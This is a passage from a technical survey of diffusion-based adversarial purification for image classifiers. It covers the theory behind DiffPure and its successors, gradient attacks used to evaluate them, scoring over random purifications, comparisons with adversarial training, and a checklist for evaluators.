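$$x(t-\Delta)=x(t)+\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x(t)+2\,s(x(t),t)\big]\Delta+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z_t.$$

Here, s is the network's estimate of the score, β(t) is the rate at which the first stage adds noise, and z_t is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term in the brackets undoes the fading, and the second moves the image towards more probable images. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so t\* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. The unmodified classifier then labels the result.

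DiffPure uses the posterior sampler described earlier, except that the starting image also contains the attacker's perturbation e. It therefore returns a plausible clean version of x + e, and the defender hopes that this version has the same label as the original image x.

### How much noise to add

The noise level controls how much of an image's fine detail survives purification, as a simple example shows. Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first is its class, +1 or −1. The second is a fine detail, Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, that is unrelated to the class but that the classifier wrongly relies on. The attacker perturbs only the detail. If the purifier adds noise of standard deviation σ and then draws an exact posterior sample, a share 0.01/(0.01 + σ²) of the detail survives, including the perturbation, and the sampler generates the rest at random.

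| Noise σ | Share of detail and perturbation that survives | Chance that the class changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | Practically zero |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 22% |

Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but it removes the input's real detail at the same rate, and enough noise also erases the information that identifies the class. The best noise level lies between the scale of the detail and the distance between the classes. If the attacker changes the number that encodes the class, say from +1 to 0.4, extra noise only makes an error more likely.

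Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. Accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell steadily as t\* grew, for example from 91.0% at 0.075 to 89.0% at 0.1. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a given attack, first rose and then fell. It peaked at a t\* between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know exactly which value is best.

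The right noise level also depends on the images and the task. Nie and colleagues used t\* = 0.5 to recognise whether a face wears glasses. Under the same schedule, this means noise of more than 400 brightness levels per pixel, which exceeds the full range. Glasses can survive this because they cover thousands of pixels in a large photograph and the noise averages out over them, whereas a single letter on a web page covers far fewer.

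### What the two theorems prove

Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with two theorems. The first compares the distribution p of clean images with the distribution q of attacked ones as both go through the noising stage. Their relative entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\lVert\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\rVert_2^2,$$

which is never positive. The proof follows how each density spreads out over time, and the two distributions keep approaching each other until they are equal. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise washes out the perturbation.

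That conclusion doesn't follow for any particular image. Passing two distributions through the same random process cannot make them easier to tell apart, even if the process replaces every picture with a grey square. *LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem for diffusion in discrete steps using little more than this fact. Two distributions can also match perfectly while every label is wrong. For example, if the signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability and an attacker flips every sign, p and q are identical from the start. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a purified image has the same class as the original.

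The added noise hides little of the perturbation to a single image. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is about 275 brightness levels, while noise at t\* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 43 levels in any one direction. The noisy versions of the two images are therefore centred more than six standard deviations apart. Someone who had both images could tell which one a noisy version came from, with an error rate below one in a thousand. The perturbation is hard to detect only when the denoiser has no information about its direction.

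The second theorem concerns one image. If the norm of the estimated score never exceeds C_s/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2\le\lVert e\rVert_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,$$

where x̂ is the purified image, γ is half the total of β(t) up to t\*, C_δ is roughly the square root of twice the number of pixel values, and the e under the square root is Euler's number. The right-hand side is never smaller than ‖e‖, the size of the perturbation, and it is smallest at t\* = 0, when the defender does nothing. The theorem limits the damage that purification can do, but it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the clean one.

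The limit is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.1 and a probability of 99%, the middle term alone is about 13.9, while Liu and Wei's purified images were about 3.6 from the clean ones. The perturbation measures 1.08 on the same scale.

Zollicoffer and colleagues add a lower bound: the denoised image's average distance from the clean image is at least the error of the best possible denoiser at that noise level, minus the size of the perturbation. Since that error grows with the noise, even a perfect diffusion model loses some content. Their numerical curves use the formula for a signal that is either +1 or −1, so they show the general trend but not how large the error would be for photographs.

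### Projection onto natural images

The usual explanation of purification is that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel arrays, a perturbation pushes an image out of that region, and the diffusion model brings it back. If the model returned the image to its starting point, the purified image would be closer to the clean image than the attacked image was.

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images farther from the clean originals. The average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64 with the standard random sampler, and to 2.81 with a sampler that adds no fresh noise in its reverse steps. Structural similarity, which is closer to human judgement than pixel distance, also got worse. They found the same with several kinds of attack, with random noise in place of an attack, and on ImageNet.

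This test does not rule out a weaker version of the explanation, in which the purifier could return a different natural image with the same label. Liu and Wei found that purification brought the distribution of attacked images closer to the distribution of clean ones. But across purifiers and noise levels, a closer match did not reliably correspond to higher robust accuracy.

*Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that realism matters much. Cutting the number of reverse steps from 100 to 25 made a simple sampler's score for generating images from scratch five times worse, but lowered robust accuracy by only about one point. Zhang, Luo and Zhang suggest that a purifier makes smaller numerical errors than a generator because it starts from a lightly noised image rather than pure noise. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out an effect of realism on purified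 images.

### Randomness

Another explanation is that an attacker can't predict what a random purifier will do. Nie and colleagues found early evidence for this when they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but robust accuracy fell by 31 points.

In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang described an extreme case in which a diffusion model runs both its forward and reverse stages deterministically. The reverse stage then retraces the forward stage and returns the input exactly, with the attack intact. They also varied the amount of fresh noise in the reverse stage continuously. On handwritten digits, three-quarters of the standard noise strength worked best, though the differences were small.

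The noise that remains after each reverse step is normally part new noise and part the sampler's estimate of the noise already present. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of new noise from zero to one. Robust accuracy rose throughout, so the paper's method uses only new noise. This shows that more randomness makes a given attack less successful, but not that it removes more of the perturbation.

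Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separate the two effects in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would draw, which turns the purifier into a fixed function. If purification worked by removing the perturbation, knowing these numbers should help the attacker little.

Liu, Liu and colleagues compared a purifier that adds noise in both the forward and reverse stages with one that adds it only in the forward stage. An attacker who knew the forward noise broke the forward-only purifier almost completely, while the other kept much of its robustness. The two-stage purifier lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the random numbers for both stages. Forward noise therefore can't be the whole explanation for the robustness, although the first theorem would suggest that it is. The researchers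 conclude that these purifiers mainly steer attackers away from the most damaging direction.

Real attackers rarely know the random numbers in advance, so randomness can be a legitimate defence. But it protects the classifier only if no single perturbation works for most draws of those numbers, and an attack may fail to find such a perturbation because it averaged over too few draws.

Liu and Wei describe the effect with angles. Each set of random numbers has a most damaging direction, and an attacker who doesn't know the numbers has to choose a compromise between many such directions. If the compromise has a cosine of 0.5 with the most damaging direction for the numbers actually drawn, and the classifier's decision boundary is roughly flat there, a perturbation of size 8 is only as effective as one of size 4 in the most damaging direction.

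### Compression with fixed random numbers

Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows every random number, which Liu and Wei attribute to compression. They took many slightly different versions of an image, typically about 1.00 from their centre. Purification increased that distance to 3.28 when the versions were given different random numbers, but reduced it to 0.24 when they were all given the same ones. The purifier thus moves every image a long way, but with the same random numbers it moves neighbouring images almost identically.

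Both can happen in the model with a class and a detail. When σ = 0.3, the sampler keeps a tenth of the detail and generates the rest at random. If the attacker shifts the detail by 0.05, the purified detail is typically 0.13 from the true one, more than twice as far as the attacked detail. But if two images whose details differ by 0.05 go through the sampler with the same random numbers, their outputs differ by only 0.005.

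Liu and Wei found that the more a diffusion model compressed the neighbourhood of an image, the more robust it was against an attacker who knew the random numbers. They attribute the compression to the score, which points inwards from all sides of the region of natural images. Perturbations that lead out of this region shrink, but those along it remain largely intact, as in the subspace example.

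A fourfold reduction would shrink a perturbation of 8 levels to about 2, if the purifier compressed the attacker's chosen direction as much as an average one. The remaining perturbation might still fool a classifier, since a change of about one level fooled GoogLeNet. An attacker will also look for directions that the purifier compresses less than average.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, added random noise of plus or minus 16 levels to an image, purified it, and compared the result pixel by pixel with the purified version of the unaltered image. They did this with five noise patterns and sorted each pixel's colour values into three groups, according to whether the output value hardly changed, changed in the same direction every time even though the noise at that pixel had different signs, or varied with the noise.

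Many values fell into the middle group, and fewer stayed unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers mostly suppress perturbations or redirect them into a consistent change, and rarely reverse them. This fits Liu and Wei's finding that purified images don't return to the clean original.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the researchers used random signs, whereas an attacker would choose them. The results for random purifiers also have a statistical problem. Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs for each image, but compared all five noisy versions with the same average for the unaltered image. An error in that average pushes all five differences in the same direction. Even if a purifier's output didn't depend on the noise, chance could put up to a third of the values in the middle group. Deterministic purifiers, such as JPEG compression, don't have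 this problem.

### Newer designs

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image, pixel and frequency. Several later designs vary the amount across one of these to keep more of the image's content for the same protection.

SSNI (sample-specific score-aware noise injection, 2025) sets the noise level for each input from the norm of the score at that input. By Tweedie's formula, this norm is proportional to how far a denoiser would move the image. A large norm suggests that the image is unusual or attacked, so SSNI adds more noise. This rule should help ordinary clean images, which get less noise. But an attacker who knows the rule can look for perturbations that keep the score small, and a clean image with an unusual texture may get too much noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) notes that SSNI keeps DiffPure's Gaussian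 noise and reverse stage, and proposes learning the noise itself.

Divide-and-Conquer (2025) uses a mask to add strong noise to the pixels the classifier relies on most and little noise to the others. The reverse stage then has to handle two noise levels in one image. The approach makes sense if the attacker concentrates on the same pixels. However, those pixels also contain the content that determines the label, and the defender has to compute the mask from an image that may have been attacked.

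*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. On clean images, the network relied mainly on similar patches. On attacked images that looked the same to a person, it gave weight to distant and dissimilar patches, and its reconstructions were poor. The defence adjusts the input to reduce this disturbance in the relations between patches. Dou and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error grows at least in proportion to the square of the disturbance, apart from a constant. A low error therefore suggests that the relations between patches are undisturbed, but it does not guarantee the right label.

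*MANI-Pure* (2025) adds more noise at frequencies where the input's spectrum is weak and less to the coarse structure, on the premise that attacks concentrate in high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. The Wiener filter similarly suppresses weak frequencies most. Both are vulnerable to an attacker who moves the perturbation into low frequencies, as with the uniform change to the four-pixel wall. DiffPure already has trouble with low-frequency changes, and Nie and colleagues report that it can't defend against corruptions of colour.

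Zollicoffer and colleagues instead use repeated short rounds of noising and denoising, typically 10 to 40, after a low-rank approximation of the image has removed some of the perturbation. In the model with a class and a detail, one round with σ = 0.5 leaves 4% of the perturbation and changes the class 3.4% of the time. Five rounds with σ = 0.1 leave 3% and almost never change the class. Repetition works well here because the detail varies much less than the distance between the classes. Classes of photographs are not separated as clearly, and an imperfect denoiser adds error in every round.

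NADD, by contrast, amplifies the noise in both the forward and the reverse stage. To preserve the content, it steers the reverse stage to keep the purified image between a minimum and a maximum distance from the original. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues justify the minimum on the grounds that attacked images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so many of the images immediately around them are wrongly classified. During an attack, though, the defender can measure distances only from the attacked image.

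NADD is also faster, because it uses a diffusion model that needs fewer steps. On one H100, a processor for AI, it purifies an ImageNet picture in 29 steps and 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for the strongest earlier purifier in the comparison. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues conjecture that the added noise helps by disrupting attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which would mean that much of the gain in robustness comes from randomness.

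Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to improve the removal of adversarial perturbations by training the diffusion model on attacks. Their method finds a perturbation that makes a classifier err, then replaces the perturbation's values with Gaussian values of the same rank, so the largest value is replaced by the largest Gaussian one. The result keeps the pattern of the attack but has the distribution the diffusion model requires. The model then learns to remove it together with ordinary noise.

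This raised robust accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and also helped when the attacker knew all the random numbers. Perturbations chosen to increase the squared error brought no gain when used in the same way.

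## Testing a denoising defence against attackers who know it

A purifier's measured robust accuracy depends partly on the attack used to test it, because a weak attack can miss harmful perturbations. For diffusion purifiers, this measured accuracy has fallen a long way since 2022, largely because researchers developed better attacks. Figures in this section are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

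### Attacking the whole pipeline

Write T(y, r) for the purified version of a received image y, where r stands for the purifier's random numbers, and g for the classifier. An attacker who knows the defence looks for the perturbation e within the budget that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_r\,L\big(g(T(x+e,\,r)),\,c\big).$$

An attack on the classifier alone maximises L(g(x + e), c) instead. A purifier may well disrupt a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it, so a test with such perturbations covers only attackers who don't know that the purifier exists.

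To search efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By the chain rule, this is the classifier's gradient at the purified image multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the purifier. Some purifiers make this gradient useless for the search even though adversarial inputs still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

If a purifier rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and an attacker's gradient-based search can't start. But adding 8 levels to a wall of brightness 100 still raises the purified brightness from 96 to 112 and changes the label from dark to light.

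Randomness can also hide a weakness, since the most damaging direction changes with the random numbers. Long computations cause a different problem, because they can make the gradient extremely small or large. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, only 0.003% of it is left, and if each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

### The 2018 case study

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from a single machine learning conference. Each defence's inventors had argued, but not proved, that it withstands white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking caused by their own design. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the budgets the inventors had chosen.

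Where a step in a defence had no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the real step on the forward pass but used the derivative of a similar smooth function on the backward pass. They named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In its simplest form, the backward pass treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

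PixelDefend, an early purifier, kept an accuracy of only 9% against attackers who knew the defence. Defense-GAN kept 55% on handwritten digits, but only because flaws in its generator hindered an attack that would in theory have reduced its accuracy to zero.

Adversarial training, which does not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with a standard set of attacks, now lists the same method at 44.04%. Years of better attacks have lowered the figure by only about three points.

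The case study also produced a list of checks for whether an attack is working. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search misses. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and it should reach zero when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image. If a test fails any of these checks, the attack is probably not working, and the measured accuracy is poor evidence of robustness.

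### Approximate gradients for diffusion purifiers

DiffPure runs a neural network about 100 times for each image. The usual way of computing gradients stores the intermediate results of every run, which takes more memory than most processors have. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. It is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Other researchers resorted to BPDA.

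Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long chain with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise. The short chain fits in memory, so they could compute its gradient directly and use it as a stand-in for the real one. They tested 512 images and compared their results with those of the earlier gradient methods:

| Purifier | Earlier gradients | Robust accuracy with them | With better gradients |
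|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers each step towards the received image | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, which repeatedly moves the image along the estimated score | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, a purifier that uses no diffusion model | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |

The purifiers in the two columns are the same, so the whole difference comes from the attack. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence built on a differential equation. When the attack used the adjoint method, SODEF seemed to raise its classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. When the attack used direct gradients, robust accuracy was 49.3%, lower than without the defence.

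The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under projected gradient descent with averaging over random draws. Dou and colleagues cite later work that ranked the two attacks the same way, but they still tested their own purifier with AutoAttack to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. That comparison isn't fair if AutoAttack is weaker against one kind of defence than the other.

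Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain why BPDA works on some purifiers but not others. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so BPDA can reasonably approximate them as doing nothing. A diffusion purifier changes the structure of even a clean image, so the same approximation gives the attacker the wrong direction.

BPDA is still used because it takes little computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it for its adaptive test, on the grounds that gradients through the full diffusion process are too computationally demanding. Given the results for images, the error rates it reports under this attack could be far too low.

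### Exact gradients

Checkpointing makes exact gradients practical by reducing the memory they require. The computer stores only the image after each step, then repeats that step's internal calculations when the gradient computation reaches the step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a purifier with up to 1,500 steps and found that checkpointing doubled the computing time but kept memory use constant, while the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps.

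Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in every earlier implementation they inspected. In some, rounding made the repeated steps use slightly different times from the original ones, and the differences built up along the chain. Others averaged over too few random draws, which made the gradients noisy. In guided purifiers such as GDMP, the received image also influences every step through the guidance, but the software ignored those paths.

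Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and repeated earlier tests that had judged each attacked image on one purification. Liu, Liu and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 62.1% for DiffPure, which fell to 48.1% in the repeated test. GDMP's fell from 24.5% to 19.5%. Du and colleagues, using their own exact gradients, measured 45.7% for DiffPure, and Lee and Kim's figure was 46.8%. The three groups' figures for DiffPure are within three points of each other, although the groups used different images and attack settings. DiffPure's accuracy on this single-purification measure is probably close to 46%, and better gradients alone are unlikely to lower it much further.

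The robust accuracy reported for less studied purifiers may still be much too high. Du and colleagues tested one that takes 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy function, a network that assigns low values to plausible images. The original BPDA test had reported a robust accuracy of 54.9%, but with exact gradients it was 6.1%.

Those two figures come from slightly different networks. The purifier moves along the gradient of the energy, so an attack on it needs second derivatives. These were zero almost everywhere in the original network, so Du and colleagues trained a smooth version with usable ones. The fair comparison is within the smooth version, where BPDA left 49.8% and exact gradients left 6.1%. The original network may be equally weak, but the same attack can't test this because the second derivatives it needs are almost all zero.

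### One random purification or many

A random purifier can classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose each run goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The image then survives M submissions with probability (1 − p)^M. The table shows how much the result depends on the way of scoring:

| Chance of error per purification | One purification is correct | All ten are correct | The majority of 101 is correct |
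|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | Practically 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | Practically 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 2% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a defence should not be tested with a single purification when the attacker can try again. For example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition login needs only one success. With DiffPure, 46.3% of attacked images were classified correctly after some purifications and incorrectly after others.

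They also proved that an unbiased estimate of survival over M submissions requires at least M purifications of each image, and that with fewer the natural estimate tends to be too high. For DiffPure and ten submissions, one purification per image suggested that 59.6% of images would survive, when 41.7% did. (The paper attaches these figures to the opposite labels, but only this order fits the theorem and makes the difference an overestimate.)

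Kassis and colleagues combined this stricter scoring with their corrected gradients. They purified each image ten new times at each step of the attack and counted it as robust only if none of its purifications led to an error. In the *DiffHammer* tests, DiffPure's accuracy under the standard attack had been 36.9%. With corrected gradients, the standard attack reduced it to 17.19%, and two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers reduced it to 15.6% and 10.2%. GDMP's accuracy under the standard attack fell from 31.1% to 7.0%.

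This score is harsh in two ways. First, a random purifier makes some errors even without an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure classified 91.0% of clean images correctly on an average run, but only 76.6% on all ten runs. The attack's effect is therefore the drop from about 77% rather than from 91%. Second, the attack takes up to 100 steps, so an image can fail on any of up to 1,000 purifications. If the chance of error stayed at 0.1% per purification, an image would fail this test 63% of the time, but an attacker with ten submissions would succeed only 1% of the time.

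Du and colleagues avoid the second problem by separating the attack from the scoring. They save the attacked images and then purify each one again with fresh random numbers. They average the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications because results from a single purification are unstable. In three repeats on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification and from 55% to 58% with 50.

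A website that lets people resubmit a rejected picture should score its defence by the worst result over many random draws. The average is a better guide for a system that processes each input only once, at a time the attacker can't choose.

The two groups also disagree about how to attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all draws is wasteful when the draws have different weak directions, because the gradients partly cancel. Their attack gives more weight to draws that share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues found that this barely helped when they scored DiffPure by majority vote, breaking only three more images out of 256. They also found that it did worse than the standard attack against GDMP.

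But in the stricter test on DiffPure, it broke 18 more images than the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but that is doubtful here because the difference exceeds two standard errors. An attack that concentrates on the weakest draws should do well when one error is enough, and gain little when a majority of draws must be misclassified.

### Majority voting

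A defender can reduce the effect of chance by purifying an input several times and returning the most common label. As the last column of the table shows, this removes errors that occur in a minority of draws but consistently returns those that occur in a majority. Voting therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker can't find a perturbation that works on most draws.

Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and GDMP under the standard attack, purifying each image ten times. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.5% when the ten predictions were put to a vote and 17.2% when a single error counted as failure. For GDMP, the figures were 16.8% and 7.0%. DiffPure's result with voting is close to the 42.8% that Du and colleagues found by averaging 50 purifications. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, voting raised DiffPure's accuracy from 12.1% to 29.7% with one classifier and from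 21.1% to 32.8% with another.

Voting also improves accuracy on clean inputs. In tests by Du and colleagues, averaging over 50 purifications raised it from 89.0% to 93.3%. However, this takes more computing time, since 50 purifications of 100 steps each require 5,000 runs of the diffusion network for one image.

### Low-frequency perturbations

Kassis and colleagues then defeated majority voting with perturbations that vary smoothly across the image. A purifier can't remove low frequencies without destroying the picture, so a smooth perturbation can survive many draws of the random numbers.

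Under this attack, DiffPure with majority voting kept 2.7% and 3.1% accuracy with two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and GDMP kept 0% and 0.4%. On ImageNet, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.4%. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) later ran the same attack on a version of DiffPure with a different diffusion model and measured 0% accuracy.

These figures are not comparable with those for a budget of 8/255, because the low-frequency attack has no norm budget. Instead, it limits a perceptual distance, which measures how differently a neural network responds to the original and altered images. The limit is set at a level where earlier studies had found changes hard to notice, but Kassis and colleagues did not run their own study with human viewers. Their result shows that DiffPure fails against a second kind of small change, but it does not show that DiffPure has zero accuracy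 under the usual budget.

Replacing the ordinary classifier behind DiffPure with one that had trained on a different kind of perturbation didn't help, as accuracy was then 0.8%.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

*DiffBreak* also contains a theorem that Kassis and colleagues interpret very broadly. They take it to show that an attack that follows accurate gradients takes control of the reverse diffusion process and makes the purifier generate adversarial images, and that this invalidates the theory behind diffusion purification.

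The proof establishes something narrower. Let q(z) be the probability that the classifier mislabels a purified image z, and let Q(y) be its average over the purifier's random numbers. If all the functions involved are smooth, then

$$\nabla Q(y)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_y\,q(T(y,r))\big].$$

An attacker can estimate the gradient of the true misclassification rate by averaging the gradients from N independent draws, with a variance that falls in proportion to 1/N. So in principle, neither randomness nor mapping inputs back to natural images stops gradient-based attacks.

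The same equation holds for any smooth random preprocessor, including effective ones. If a purifier shrank every perturbation by a factor of a million, the averaged gradients would still point towards a higher misclassification rate, but no perturbation within the budget would change a label. The theorem includes neither a budget nor a lower bound on the misclassification rate an attacker can reach, so it can't show that robust accuracy is low.

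The attack also does not alter the diffusion model. The model's weights stay fixed, even though the proof's notation shows them as depending on the input. The distribution of purified images does change with the input, but this would be true of a perfect purifier too, since it has to return different images for a cat and a dog.

Kassis and colleagues also conclude that the attack targets the diffusion model and not the classifier, but both networks affect which perturbation the attacker finds. Although one way of writing the gradient omits the classifier's derivative, the proof later uses an equivalent form that includes it.

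The case against these purifiers therefore rests on the experiments, which provide strong evidence against DiffPure and GDMP. A robust accuracy of 39.5% on 256 test images has a margin of error of about six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between the original and corrected figures.

### Newer purifiers

MimicDiffusion builds an image from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide each step. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues point out that the input therefore affects the loss only through this guidance. Earlier software ignored the guidance when computing gradients, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. With correct gradients, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.7% when a single misclassified purification counted as failure. The 25.8% figure better measures the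 effect of the gradient error, since the 2.7% figure also reflects much stricter scoring.

*TARO*, a defence from May 2026, is harder to judge. It starts from the received image and repeatedly moves it towards a combination of versions denoised at different noise levels. With two noise levels, Wesego and Rooshenas measured 88.3% accuracy under an attack that approximated the gradient through this loop with a single step. Accuracy was 71.1% when the attack computed the gradient through the whole loop. They warn that leaving out higher-order derivatives can badly inflate the results for such purifiers.

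A variant that also uses a model of adversarial perturbations, trained on examples of attacks, kept 87.5% accuracy under the full attack and 90.1% under the low-frequency one. These results would make it the most robust purifier in this section by a wide margin, but the 90.1% comes from only 64 images. The 87.5% comes from 128 images and AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found to be the weaker test of random purifiers. A BPDA attack on a similar variant lowered accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.0%, which more likely reflects a failed attack than a nearly perfect defence. What happened to MimicDiffusion is a reason to wait for an independent test before relying on the high figures.

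### Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

Most of these studies use WideResNets, a family of image classifiers whose names give their depth and width. That makes it possible to compare purification with adversarial training on classifiers of the same design:

| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0% |
| DiffPure, average of 50 purifications | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.3% | 42.8% |
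| Adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| DiffPure, majority of ten | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.0% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, majority of ten | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2% | 16.8% |
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial training, best on RobustBench | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The adversarially trained classifiers beat DiffPure by 25 points on the smaller network and 31 on the larger, and they run only once per image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the WideResNet-94-16 first on RobustBench in June 2026. Of the purifiers in this section, only *TARO* has comparable results.

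The leading classifiers trained on 20 million to 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones. A diffusion model generated the synthetic images for the WideResNet-70-16. Against this attacker, diffusion models have so far been more useful for making training data than for cleaning inputs.

Adversarial training has an advantage in this comparison because it prepares the classifier for the same perturbation budget used in the test. It can do much worse against other perturbations, as with the classifier that fell from 49% to 5%. Purification is meant to work against a wider range of perturbations, but the low-frequency results are a reason not to assume that it does.

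Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, but the drop is easy to miss because papers seldom report the accuracy of the same network without it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected this baseline for nearly all the models on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of matching design. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Bunzel substituted a related network where no ordinary version was available, but the CIFAR-10 gap was similar, at 7.9 points, when only exact matches were compared.

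The best recent models lose less accuracy than that. The WideResNet-28-10 in the table is 2.6 points below the undefended network. DiffPure lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points with 50 purifications and 6.1 with one, compared with the same classifier without DiffPure on the same images.

Even accuracy figures on the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, can be too high. One entry, MeanSparse, kept 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its non-differentiable step reduced this to 73.1%.

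### A procedure for evaluators

The history of these tests suggests a sequence of checks for anyone who has to judge a denoising defence:

1. State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Assume that the attacker knows both the purifier and the classifier, and the distribution of the random numbers but not their values.
2. Attack the purifier and the classifier together, with gradients through every step, loop and guidance term. On a version of the purifier short enough for ordinary gradient computation, check that both methods agree. Du and colleagues required agreement to within about one part in a million. If only approximate gradients are affordable, report the result as an upper bound that may be loose.
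3. Run more than one attack, including projected gradient descent with averaging over random draws and at least one attack that uses no gradients. Report the lowest accuracy.
4. Save the attacked images and purify each of them many times with fresh random numbers. Report the average accuracy of a single purification and the share of images that survive as many submissions as the real system would allow. If the system takes a majority vote, report the accuracy of the vote as well. Rescoring is cheap compared with repeating the attack: for the energy-based purifier it took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes.
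5. Report clean cost by running the undefended classifier on the same images, and score clean and attacked images in the same way. Give the number of images, the margin of error and the time per input.
6. Increase the budget in steps until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence. Then repeat the test with a different kind of perturbation, such as a low-frequency one.

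## Proving robustness by adding noise of one's own

Tests with attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound needs a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Exact checking is feasible only for small networks, but a defender can instead add random noise to every input and use statistics to get a proof, a method called randomized smoothing. Pixel values in this section run from 0 to 1 unless given in brightness levels.

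### Known noise around a shifted centre

The defender receives x + e and adds noise n with a chosen standard deviation σ. This noise is Gaussian, has a known level, and depends on neither the image nor the denoiser, because the defender draws it after the attacker has acted. The four assumptions an attacker could break therefore hold again. The perturbation remains, but it only moves the centre of the noise from x to x + e.

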